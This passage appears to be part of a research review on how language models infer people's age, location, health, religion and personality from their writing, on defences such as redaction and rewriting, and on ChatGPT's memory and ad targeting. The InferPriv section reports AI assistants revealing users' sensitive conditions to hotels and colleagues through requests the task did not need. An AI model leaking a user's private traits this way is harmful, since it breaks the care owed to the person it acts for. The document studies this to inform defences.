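The ETH researchers withheld their Reddit data because it contained real people's information, so their study was difficult to repeat. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) offered a substitute called SynthPAI. They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each described by the same eight kinds of attribute and a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads and wrote 7,823 comments. The models were instructed to reflect each character's life without stating the attributes. Forty volunteers tried to tell a sample of these comments from real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

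Because the researchers had invented the people, they could check a human reader's conclusions against the truth, and 83% were correct. The ETH labels may have a similar error rate, or a lower one because those readers discarded their least certain conclusions. SynthPAI still has the problem of missing cases, because its final version keeps only the 1,110 attributes, out of a possible 2,400, that a human reader had confirmed from the comments and that matched the profile.

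GPT-4 was again the best of 18 models, with 76%. Most models scored about ten points lower than on the Reddit data, partly because real people sometimes state their age, home and income in a single post, while the invented people had instructions not to. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, as they had in the ETH study, where the smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. Size is a poor guide to performance when comparing models from different families. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports that a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters beat a Qwen model with 14 billion.

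*GraphProfiler*, from September 2026, presents a system that links each guess to the posts behind it. The system guessed 86.7% of 700 SynthPAI labels correctly. Giving the model all of a user's text and asking for a guess, as the ETH study did, worked slightly better, at 88.7%. Both figures exceed GPT-4's 76%, but the difference is not a reliable measure of progress. The newer figures come from a filtered set of labels and a generous scoring rule that accepts the right country when the label is a city.

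The same paper's other test matters more because its labels come from the users. PANDORA is a collection of real Reddit histories in which people display their age or sex in a tag beside their username. The researchers removed comments flagged as stating either fact outright, which left 208 users and 93,591 comments. GraphProfiler was right in 84.6% of cases and plain prompting in 92.1%, although plain prompting failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. Models can therefore match what people say about themselves, not only what a reader would conclude, at least for age and sex, which are two of the easier attributes. But people who display these details beside their username may write more freely about them.

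All the GraphProfiler runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The most striking result with late-2026 models is about identifying authors rather than inferring their traits. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, gave the correct username for 69% of comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the past year. The comments were newer than its training data, so it could not have memorised them and instead recognised the writers from their earlier work.

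A model's ability to recognise an author depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has already seen. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified none of the accounts with no earlier activity in the forum. Most people who use a chatbot have probably published too little for a model to recognise them. For prolific writers, the risk is larger than the attribute tests suggest, because anyone who has the username can find everything else posted under it, including facts that the original text does not hint at.

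### Deleting the obvious details

The simplest protection is to remove personal details before anyone else sees the text. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft tool that finds names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, along with words such as "husband". They used asterisks to replace anything the tool was more than 40% sure about. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% on the original text to 55% on the redacted text. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the test on SynthPAI, where GPT-4 still got about half the locations right.

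The ETH study also breaks down the results by the difficulty rating human readers gave each label. The figures cover the five attributes the tool could remove: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty for a human reader | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
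| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Removing personal details lowers GPT-4's accuracy by about 41 points at level 1, the easiest, but only about 14 at level 3. At level 1 the writer more or less states the fact, as in "i am an enterpreneur", and the tool can find and remove the word. At level 3 the reader has to reason from context, as with the Singapore comment containing "kaypoh" and "leh". The tool would delete "Malaysia" because it is a place name, but would probably leave the dialect words and the mention of a hawker centre, because it removes words by type and subtle cues usually consist of words outside those types.

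Level 4 looks like an exception, since accuracy falls by more than 30 points. Many of its examples depend on a name that a human reader would have to look up, such as Stanley Park in the comment about transit zones, and deletion removes that name. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on only 13 labels. GPT-4 got nine right before deletion and eight afterwards.

GPT-4 still inferred 43.9% of the attributes that readers had found easiest (first row). The tool may have missed some plain statements, and a profile often contains a second cue in another comment. Zaman and Garimella found similar results in chat logs.

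A user could go further and delete whole posts. *GraphProfiler* makes this practical by identifying the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a PANDORA user's history. The researchers took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the posts it had cited and ran it again. It was still right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Deleting the cited posts therefore helps, but in most cases the remaining posts supported the same inference. A user would have to keep checking and deleting more posts. Prolific writers face a further obstacle, as Desai and colleagues point out, because deleting a post does not remove it from a model that has already learned from it.

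### Rewriting the text

A language model can recognise cues that a deletion tool misses, so researchers have also used models' inferences to anonymise text. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) describes the usual procedure. One model plays the attacker, guessing the writer's attributes and explaining each guess. A second model rewrites the text to remove the cues that the attacker used. A third checks the new version against the original for readability and meaning. The cycle repeats until the attacker finds nothing more or a set number of rounds has passed.

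In the Melbourne example, the attacker would cite "hook turn" and the rewriter might change the phrase to "waiting to turn". This would keep the complaint about the intersection. But if the commuter had wanted advice about hook turns, the rewritten message would no longer include that request.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues make the rewriting more precise by giving the rewriter the attacker's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words to which a small open model gives most weight just before it guesses an attribute. On SynthPAI, with GPT-4o as both rewriter and attacker, accuracy fell from 70.6% on the original text to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for an earlier rewriting method from ETH. But on a second set of synthetic comments, with the same model in both roles, the earlier method did marginally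 better, lowering accuracy to 25.7% against 26.7%.

Protection also varies by attribute. With a Llama 2 model as the attacker, the new method cut accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9% and on place of birth from 83.8% to 15%. Accuracy on sex fell only to 52.8%, but random guessing would be right about half the time. Income is more worrying, because accuracy fell only from 51.3% to 41.3%. It has few possible answers, so lucky guesses are common. Cues to income may also be spread through what people write about work, housing and shopping, where a rewriter cannot remove them without removing the subject.

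Yan and colleagues also propose adding a string of words after a post, chosen by a program to make the attacker's model begin its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". Without such a string, models seldom refuse to infer personal details. Google's models had the highest refusal rate in the ETH study, at 10.7%, and many of those refusals seemed to come from filters for other sensitive topics. Combined with rewriting the post, the string cut accuracy below 5% on the open models it was designed to make refuse. An attacker who guesses at random after a refusal is right about 13% to 16% of the time.

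This defence is narrow. The search needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers applied it only to open models. An attacker who notices the string can delete it. The defence is also of little use against a chatbot company, which chooses its own model and can clean the text first.

Rewriting loses some of the original meaning. A model rated the new method's rewrites for readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content, and they scored between 81% and 87%, depending on the models used. The earlier ETH method offered less privacy but scored higher, at 88% to 92%. Average scores don't distinguish a rewrite that drops a passing remark from one that drops the point of the message.

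GRASP easily found bad solutions during training. Without a limit on length, it learned to produce nearly empty texts, which reveal nothing. When the researchers rewarded it only for making the attacker guess wrongly, it disguised the cue just enough to mislead the small model it was training against, but a stronger model could still recognise it. The researchers then penalised rewrites that led to any confident guess, right or wrong, required each rewrite to be between half and twice the original length, and set a minimum score for preserving meaning. The stronger model's success is a reason for caution about all these results, because a rewrite that defeats today's attacker stays online, where a better model may read it later.

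Someone who wants a capable model to rewrite a message must usually send the original to the company that runs the model, which exposes the text they wanted to protect. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh address this with a small model that runs on the user's device. They report that it removes more private information than larger commercial models do, and that it balances protecting privacy with preserving meaning about as well or better.

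These methods suit public posts better than requests for help. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy can meet every need for privacy and usefulness. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only the details that the message's purpose does not require. Someone asking a chatbot about insulin doses could then hide their city and job, but could not hide their diabetes and still get a useful answer.

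### What an assistant's messages reveal

Some assistants now write to hotels, colleagues and restaurants on a user's behalf, using what they remember from earlier conversations. A user who has told an assistant about an illness may still expect it to keep the illness from other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipients could work out facts that the assistant had not stated.

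They invented ten users and gave the assistant 27 ordinary memories about each, covering background, preferences and daily activities. They then added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or low income. The assistant answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking or a team dinner. A separate model played the recipient, read only the reply and guessed the sender's private attributes.

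The researchers counted only combinations in which the task did not require the assistant to act on the sensitive records. For each combination, they sampled five replies and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the same attribute when the assistant had no sensitive records. They ran the whole test twice, the second time with an instruction not to overshare sensitive personal information.

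| Model | Named outright | Named outright, with privacy instruction | Recipient's first guess correct | First guess correct, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 53.7% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 59.7% | 33.4% |

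The instruction nearly eliminated explicit disclosure in four of the five models, but the recipient could still often guess the attribute because the assistants added requests to accommodate the user that the tasks did not require. For a user with diabetes, a reply might ask for a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medication. For a pregnant user, it might ask for fully cooked food and a seat near the toilets, and for a Jewish user, it might mention being back before sundown on Friday.

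Some of these cues are obvious. The researchers counted an attribute as named only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list, such as "Jewish" or "diabetic". A request for a kosher meal or a mention of carrying insulin therefore counted as an inference, although most people would call it disclosure. That rule partly explains the gap between naming and inferring. The researchers also counted the worst of five replies, which makes the rates higher than they would be for a single message. Both the users and the recipient were simulated. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable than any single percentage.

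In one variation, the researchers removed the name of the attribute from the assistant's memory but kept the surrounding facts, so that a tax record no longer mentioned diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. As in the deletion tests, this did not prevent inference. With the privacy instruction in place, the recipient's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% with the original records. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help either.

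Huang and colleagues suggest withholding memories that a task does not need, or having a second model rewrite the reply before it is sent. An assistant could also meet a need more discreetly, by asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication. Where a revealing request would still be useful, they want the assistant to explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it. This is close to the separate consent that some privacy scholars propose, and here the user could see what the recipient would learn. Asking for approval would work only if the assistant recognised which sentences were revealing, and in these tests telling the assistant to be careful was often not enough.

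## Tests on real chatbot histories

Unlike the earlier tests, Zaman and Garimella's study at Rutgers University had both complete chat histories and the users' own answers about themselves. In February 2026, 1,057 people living in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190) donated their ChatGPT histories. They joined through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They gave their age and country in a survey, and their gender came from the site's records, which list only male or female.

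The model had to guess about every donor who had sent more than ten messages, whereas the ETH researchers scored GPT-4 only on traits that a careful reader could work out.

### How the test worked

The researchers first removed messages in which users described themselves outright. To find these, they had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, check every message for statements of the writer's own age, gender or family role, and religion or background. Under their instructions, "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" counts as self-description and "How do I pay my loan?" does not.

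The instructions do not mention where people live. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which uses the same donated histories, software had replaced names and places with placeholders before they arrived. Neither the instructions nor the software would reliably catch a price in rupees, a message in Portuguese or a question about a late period, although each is a strong clue to country or sex. The test therefore shows what a model can infer after plain statements are removed, and many of the remaining clues may have been easy to interpret.

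Llama then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, writing two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer. Zaman and Garimella used the same model for filtering and guessing so that the guesser could not exploit a disclosure that a weaker filter had missed. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because the filter checked messages one at a time. The guesser received many together, so it could still infer a trait from a combination of messages that reveal nothing separately.

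To find out how much text the model needed, the researchers had it make each guess 20 times per user, first from the earliest 5% of the messages, then from the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole history.

They compared the results with two baselines. The simpler one always predicts the largest group, which means "India", "male" and "25–34" for everybody. The other is XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that used word counts, writing style, topics and sentiment. It was trained on some of the donors, with their traits supplied, and then predicted the traits of the rest, while Llama was given no such examples.

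### How often the guesses were right

Zaman and Garimella report most results as F1 scores. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Weighted F1 averages the scores for each group, giving larger groups more weight.

| Trait | Accuracy if always naming the largest group | Llama's accuracy | Weighted F1, largest group | Weighted F1, XGBoost | Weighted F1, Llama |
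|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43.1% | 81.1% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 65.9% | 76.1% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 40.1% | 52.0% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was far better than either baseline at inferring country. For gender, the F1 scores make the improvement look larger than it is. Guessing that every donor was a man would be correct for 697 of the 1,057 donors (66%), while Llama was correct for 76%. The constant guess gets a low F1 score because it never identifies a woman. For age, Llama barely improved on XGBoost, which suggests that knowledge of the world helps less with age than with country.

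The researchers did not repeat the guessing on the unfiltered histories, so the figures do not measure how much removing self-descriptions protected users.

Zaman and Garimella measured the smallest portion of a history at which the model's guess became correct and stayed correct as they added more text. The median was 70% for age but 5%, the smallest portion they tried, for both country and gender. The median donor had sent 427 messages, so 5% of a typical history is about 20 messages.

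This measure makes the model look better than it is, because it covers only users whom the model eventually got right. The model needed an average of 21% of the history for men and 37% for women, but a model that tends to answer "male" will appear to recognise men quickly. Across all users, the model's accuracy on country was 59% with the first 5% of the messages and 81% with the full history.

Giving the model more of a user's history did not always improve its accuracy. It placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly from the first quarter of their histories, but only 81% from the whole. Its accuracy on age fell from 52% to 43% when the researchers gave it 65% of the history instead of 60%, then rose to 53% at 70%. The researchers do not explain these swings, which are a reason to be cautious about small differences elsewhere in the study.

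### Who the model got wrong

Of the 360 women, the model correctly identified 181, labelled 165 as men and gave no valid answer for 14. Of the 697 men, it correctly identified 623, labelled 56 as women and gave no valid answer for 18. The label "female" was correct for 181 of the 237 people who received it, but the model applied it to only about half of the women.

The model was also less accurate at inferring age for older donors. It chose the right bracket for 269 of the 389 donors aged 18 to 24, 216 of the 424 aged 25 to 34, 65 of the 185 aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 aged 45 or older.

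The model correctly identified the country of 434 of the 456 Indians, 167 of the 205 Brazilians, 155 of the 206 Nigerians and only 101 of the 190 Pakistanis. Across all four groups, it wrongly placed 98 donors in the United States and 15 in Britain, or 113 in total. It misplaced 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, so at least 27 of them must have been placed somewhere else. The counts therefore do not support the statement in Zaman and Garimella's discussion that about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians were misread as American or British. The precision figures imply that the model also wrongly placed about 60 people in India, and many of these may have been Pakistanis.

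The 600 explanations that the researchers read, 200 for each trait, contained four recurring stereotypes.

The first is the association of men with technical subjects, such as cybersecurity and networking, and with business plans. Zaman and Garimella link this association to the 165 women the model labelled as men. The model also treated technical skill as Western. When Nigerian or Pakistani users showed advanced knowledge of software, the explanations cited that knowledge as evidence that they lived in the United States or Britain.

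A third stereotype was that people who write fluent English are American, unless the text contains local slang, a currency or some other regional marker. This affected Brazilians less, since most people who write to a chatbot in Portuguese live in Brazil. The fourth was that people with contemporary interests are young. Users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software, for example, were assigned to younger age brackets.

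The model guessed each trait separately, so stereotypes can lead it to get several traits of the same user wrong. For example, it might profile a 50-year-old Pakistani woman who asks about network security in good English as a young American man.

A second researcher checked 60 of the 600 codings and agreed with 91.7% of them, so it is fairly certain that the stereotypes appear in the explanations. The study did not test whether the stereotypes caused the answers, for example by replacing a user's questions about Linux with questions about gardening and seeing whether the label changed.

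Zaman and Garimella conclude that the model harms people who fit its assumptions by exposing them, and harms others by mislabelling them. A young male developer may therefore most need a way to refuse an inference, while an older woman in the same job may most need a way to correct one.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers repeated the test on Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. These donors also reported their religion, caste, education, monthly income and vote in the 2024 general election. Zaman and Garimella chose not to test whether a model could infer caste, because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling.

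| Trait (weighted F1) | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Monthly income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Voting preference | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The study gives no baseline for the three sensitive attributes: religion, income and voting preference. This matters most for religion, because about four-fifths of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of these donors, answering "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, the same as the model scored using the chats. The score of 0.83 using YouTube searches is more likely to reflect real information about individuals.

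The searches contained much more direct evidence of religion. Some users had looked for instructions on Muslim prayer, and others for a Hindu hymn. When a user had made no such search, the model relied on proxies, such as the script they searched in (Urdu or Hindi) and the television dramas they looked for (Pakistani or Indian).

Income was difficult to infer from any source. The model associated business software and premium services with high earners, and budget shopping and government exam applications with low earners. But well-paid people also search for ordinary things, and students look up products they cannot afford. Voting preference was even harder to infer. The model had only three options (the ruling party, the main opposition or another party), and its best score, 0.52, came from the chats.

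The differences between sources are often small. Gender predictions from Google searches scored 0.02 higher than those from chats, which amounts to recognising about 23 of the 38 women in the group instead of 20.

The model failed to identify any of the 18 users aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. This suggests that the main problem is the model's assumptions about older people, since four different records seem unlikely to all lack clues to age.

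The researchers tested each source separately, so the study leaves open how much a company could learn by combining them.

### Health

The donors did not report any illnesses, so their answers cannot show how well a model infers an undisclosed diagnosis from real chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used Llama to sort 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 people and found that they disclosed personal health information in 21.3% of them. The share was 27% for women and 18% for men. Two researchers checked 200 of Llama's classifications and accepted 94%.

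The category is broad. In about two-fifths of these conversations, users mainly disclosed their age, gender or occupation as background to a question about health or fitness. Another quarter concerned topics such as diet, exercise and sleep. Active symptoms accounted for 16%, and stigmatized conditions, including mental illness, HIV and drug use, accounted for 8%, or about 3,100 conversations. The company hardly needs to infer anything about the users in this last group, because they state the condition themselves.

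*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026) comes closer to measuring health inference, but it involved no real users. The researchers took 240 profiles from a large American health survey, 80 for each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a person with each profile and talked to a chatbot played by GPT-5.4, which could not see the profile. The researchers instructed Claude to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. Conversations averaged about 12 user messages. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes, and the researchers scored the guesses against the profile.

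In a typical conversation, the model found enough evidence to guess roughly nine attributes. Its first guess was right for an average of 6.9 of them, or a third of the profile. The average rose to 8.5 when an attribute counted as correct if any of three guesses was right. The study's overall accuracy of 76.5% covers only the attributes the model attempted.

The model correctly inferred 15 of the 21 attributes from the most revealing conversation within three guesses, and 11 on the first guess. Among other things, it inferred that the person was a 43-year-old married mother who diagnosed or treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

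Allowing three guesses makes some of these attributes too easy to infer. The survey grades psychological distress at only three levels, so three different guesses must include the right one. Two guesses are enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person has had counselling.

The researchers also left explicit statements in the transcripts. If the simulated user mentioned her therapist, the model's answer that she was in counselling counted as correct, so the scores combine traits the user disclosed with traits the model inferred.

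To check how realistic the synthetic conversations were, the researchers compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence of about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the mix of attributes differed. Current or past mental health conditions came up in 98% of the synthetic conversations and 58% of the real ones. Sex was apparent in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones, and age in 47% and 88%. The study therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about personal characteristics such as age and sex.

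It provides little evidence about other sensitive attributes. The model guessed at physical illness in one of 240 conversations and at income in eight, where its first guess was right three times. A conversation about low mood may reveal a diagnosis of depression without revealing the user's diabetes or income.

### Personality

Revealing someone's personality is usually less damaging than revealing an illness, but personality interests anyone who wants to adapt a message to its reader. Psychologists commonly describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Scores from a short questionnaire serve as the ground truth.

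For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on these conversations to place each user in one of three classes for each personality trait. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time. The trained models beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that they did not in others.

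In the best-known result, accuracy at inferring extraversion from conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative increase, so if the baseline was 33%, the models were right about 48% of the time.

Press coverage made the results sound stronger. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 61% for these users, who lived in the United States and Britain. A Polish article, GeekWeek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, gives the full range, 35.0% to 61.8% depending on the data. The lower end is close to chance. The upper end is the best result from many combinations of trait and conversation type, some of which would score well by luck.

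The articles also differ on which traits are easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. The difference may partly reflect what people talk about. Zufferey told reporters that conversations about relationships reveal more about extraversion, and those about religion more about conscientiousness, because they raise questions of duty. According to both articles, longer histories gave better results.

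A chatbot can infer personality much more accurately when it is instructed to learn about it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), ChatGPT inferred users' traits from conversations held under different instructions. When it was instructed to learn about personality, its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.44 with users' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.11 in the weakest condition. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring these figures shows that the estimates account for about 19% of the variation between people in the first case and 1% in the second.

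The instructions for a chatbot that assesses personality can be short. The one in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) is given a trait to explore and an opening question, and is told that the conversation is like coffee with a friend. It asks a follow-up question only if the first answer is vague. A user might freely disclose information without realising that the questions amounted to a personality test.

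Other studies have found that models' scores do not measure personality traits well. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models read people's answers to open-ended questions and rated each trait from 1 to 5. Several of the correlations between these ratings and people's own questionnaire answers were near zero. The "conversations" were closer to interviews than to chatbot use, as were those in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), which tested GPT-4o. Interviews ask people to talk about themselves, so weak results there give little reason to expect accurate inferences from requests to fix code or draft an email.

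Current evidence suggests that ordinary chats give only a weak indication of a user's personality. A weak estimate could still help someone who sends millions of messages and needs only a small average improvement, but it would describe any one user poorly.

### How a chatbot company's position differs

The situation in Zaman and Garimella's experiment is most like that of an outsider, such as a researcher or a litigant, who obtains logs without names. A chatbot company has several advantages over that outsider.

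The researchers chose an open model that they could run on their own computers, in a compressed version, but others could use a better one. In a small trial with 100 guesses per trait, the model with 70 billion parameters placed 83% of users in the right country, compared with 68% for a version with 8 billion. A leading commercial model might do better still, although it might refuse to guess.

The company also has observed data and the messages that the filter removed. It can usually tell a user's country from the internet connection, so it has the least need to infer country, the trait with the highest score in the study. It would have more reason to infer traits that its records lack, such as religion, income and health, but there is the least evidence from real chats for these.

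Some users state their age or religion, which gives the company labelled examples for training a classifier to infer these traits in everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum worry about this use of information that a minority volunteers. In the experiment, XGBoost trained on only about 850 donors at a time and predicted age almost as well as Llama. A company could train on millions of users. It could also leave people unlabelled when the evidence is weak, whereas the experiment's instructions required an answer for every user.

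Llama officially supports eight languages, including English, Hindi and Portuguese, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* notes that it did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa. A company whose model handles those languages better would miss fewer clues. But the donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, which may have made them easier to profile than the general population.

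The participants were also volunteers. The payment may have attracted people who do not mind sharing their chats, and people whose histories recorded an abortion or a large debt had good reason not to take part. The histories that companies hold may therefore contain more sensitive material than the ones researchers have tested.

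## What chatbot companies infer, store and use for advertising

The experiments on public posts and donated chats show what a company could infer about its users, but not that any company does so. Records that people obtain about themselves are better evidence of what companies do, because they show some of what a company has stored. Companies also publish policies on what they use for advertising, but outsiders can rarely check whether the software follows them.

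### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, called memories, and use them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, from February 2026, examined 2,050 memories in ChatGPT data donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained the data using their right under the GDPR. Fifteen of the 80 had no memories in their data.

The researchers checked whether the user had asked for each note by searching the user's message for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They found such a request for 84 notes, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. That figure may be slightly too high, because it would include notes that users requested in other words. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

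OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asks. Using GPT-4o to check the notes against the GDPR's definitions, the researchers found personal data in 28% of them and special category data in 7%, or about 144 notes. Even if all 84 requested notes were among these 144, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 without a request. Of the participants, 54% had at least one note with special category data, and 35% had one about their health.

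These shares depend heavily on the model's labelling. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English notes and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% on average. Labelling errors are a serious problem when the category is rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary note in 20, false alarms would make up about 70% of the notes it counted as special category data. The 54% is even less certain, because users with memories had about 30 notes each and one wrong label is enough to count a user as having sensitive data stored. The model may also have missed some sensitive notes.

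GPT-4o found information about the user's state of mind in 52% of the notes, and its labels for this category matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The category is broad, and almost three-quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which included any preference or goal. About 14% recorded an emotion, for example that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

A note that a user is lonely may only repeat what the user said. To separate repetition from inference, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each note with everything the user had written. It classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as following logically from the user's words, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At most 23% of the notes were therefore inferences, and the true share is probably lower, because some of the apparently unsupported notes may have come from uploaded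 files that GPT-4o had no access to. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

The 77% figure is a better guide than the one in the paper's summary, which states that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words.

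ChatGPT's memory therefore consists mostly of what users have told it. The privacy problem comes more from storing facts users mentioned in passing, which ChatGPT could bring up in unrelated conversations, than from guessing facts they never stated.

Most of what users reveal never becomes a memory. GPT-4o also looked for personal data in the roughly 20,900 messages that had not led to a saved note, and produced a less revealing version of 12,784 of them. The saved notes are therefore a poor measure of what a company could learn from the chats. ChatGPT is also no longer limited to these notes. OpenAI states in its current help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT may also refer to recent chats, including when it selects an advertisement. Users can read and delete a saved note, but a chat doesn't list what a model might infer from it.

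### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It extended them to 31 European countries in late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, usually in a labelled box below ChatGPT's answer.

Two OpenAI engineering leads, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the system that selects ChatGPT ads in October. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, a language model called the orchestrator analyses the conversation and condenses it into short summaries. It runs separately from the model that writes the answers, and OpenAI says ads do not influence those answers.

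The orchestrator then writes its own search queries. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from the engineers' post in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite National Park and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects.

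The system retrieves advertisements that match the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe situations where their advertisement might fit, but OpenAI does not treat these as rules. The pricing resembles a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid, so advertisers have little reason to bid less than the advertisement is worth to them. A lower bidder can still win if the system rates its product as more relevant. The system may also show no advertisement, which the engineers consider normal.

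An advertisement can also draw on an earlier conversation. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads business, told AdExchanger that a user who had wanted hiking shoes might see a discount on them days later while asking for help with a work email. This requires access to past chats, and anyone else who can see the screen may learn something about those chats from the advertisement. Few people would mind if colleagues saw an advertisement for shoes, but they might if it were for a divorce lawyer.

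OpenAI presents this as targeting what people want instead of who they are. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* quotes Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization partnerships, as saying that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less". But what someone wants often reveals who they are. A query such as "cheap second-hand pram" (an invented example) suggests a new baby and a tight budget. Awan's examples include facts about the person as well as their plans. In one, the system would not offer a rental car to a traveller who had said they owned a car and would drive it.

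The published accounts show that OpenAI infers what users intend to do and buy, but not that it assigns labels such as "low income" or "Muslim" for advertising. Ads matched to queries about cheap prams can still reach much the same people as a "low income" label would.

### What OpenAI keeps for advertising

OpenAI keeps a history of the ads a user has seen or interacted with, and a list of topics it uses to make ads more relevant. Search Engine Land described an early version of the settings in which this list was called "interests" and held preferences inferred from how the user responded to ads.

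Users can view both lists and delete them without deleting their chats. OpenAI then stops using the data for advertising and removes it from its servers within 30 days. An "About this ad" panel shows why the user is seeing a particular advertisement. OpenAI's description of the controls does not mention the orchestrator's summaries or search queries, so users have no obvious way to inspect or correct these inferences, which are central to the system.

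### When past chats count

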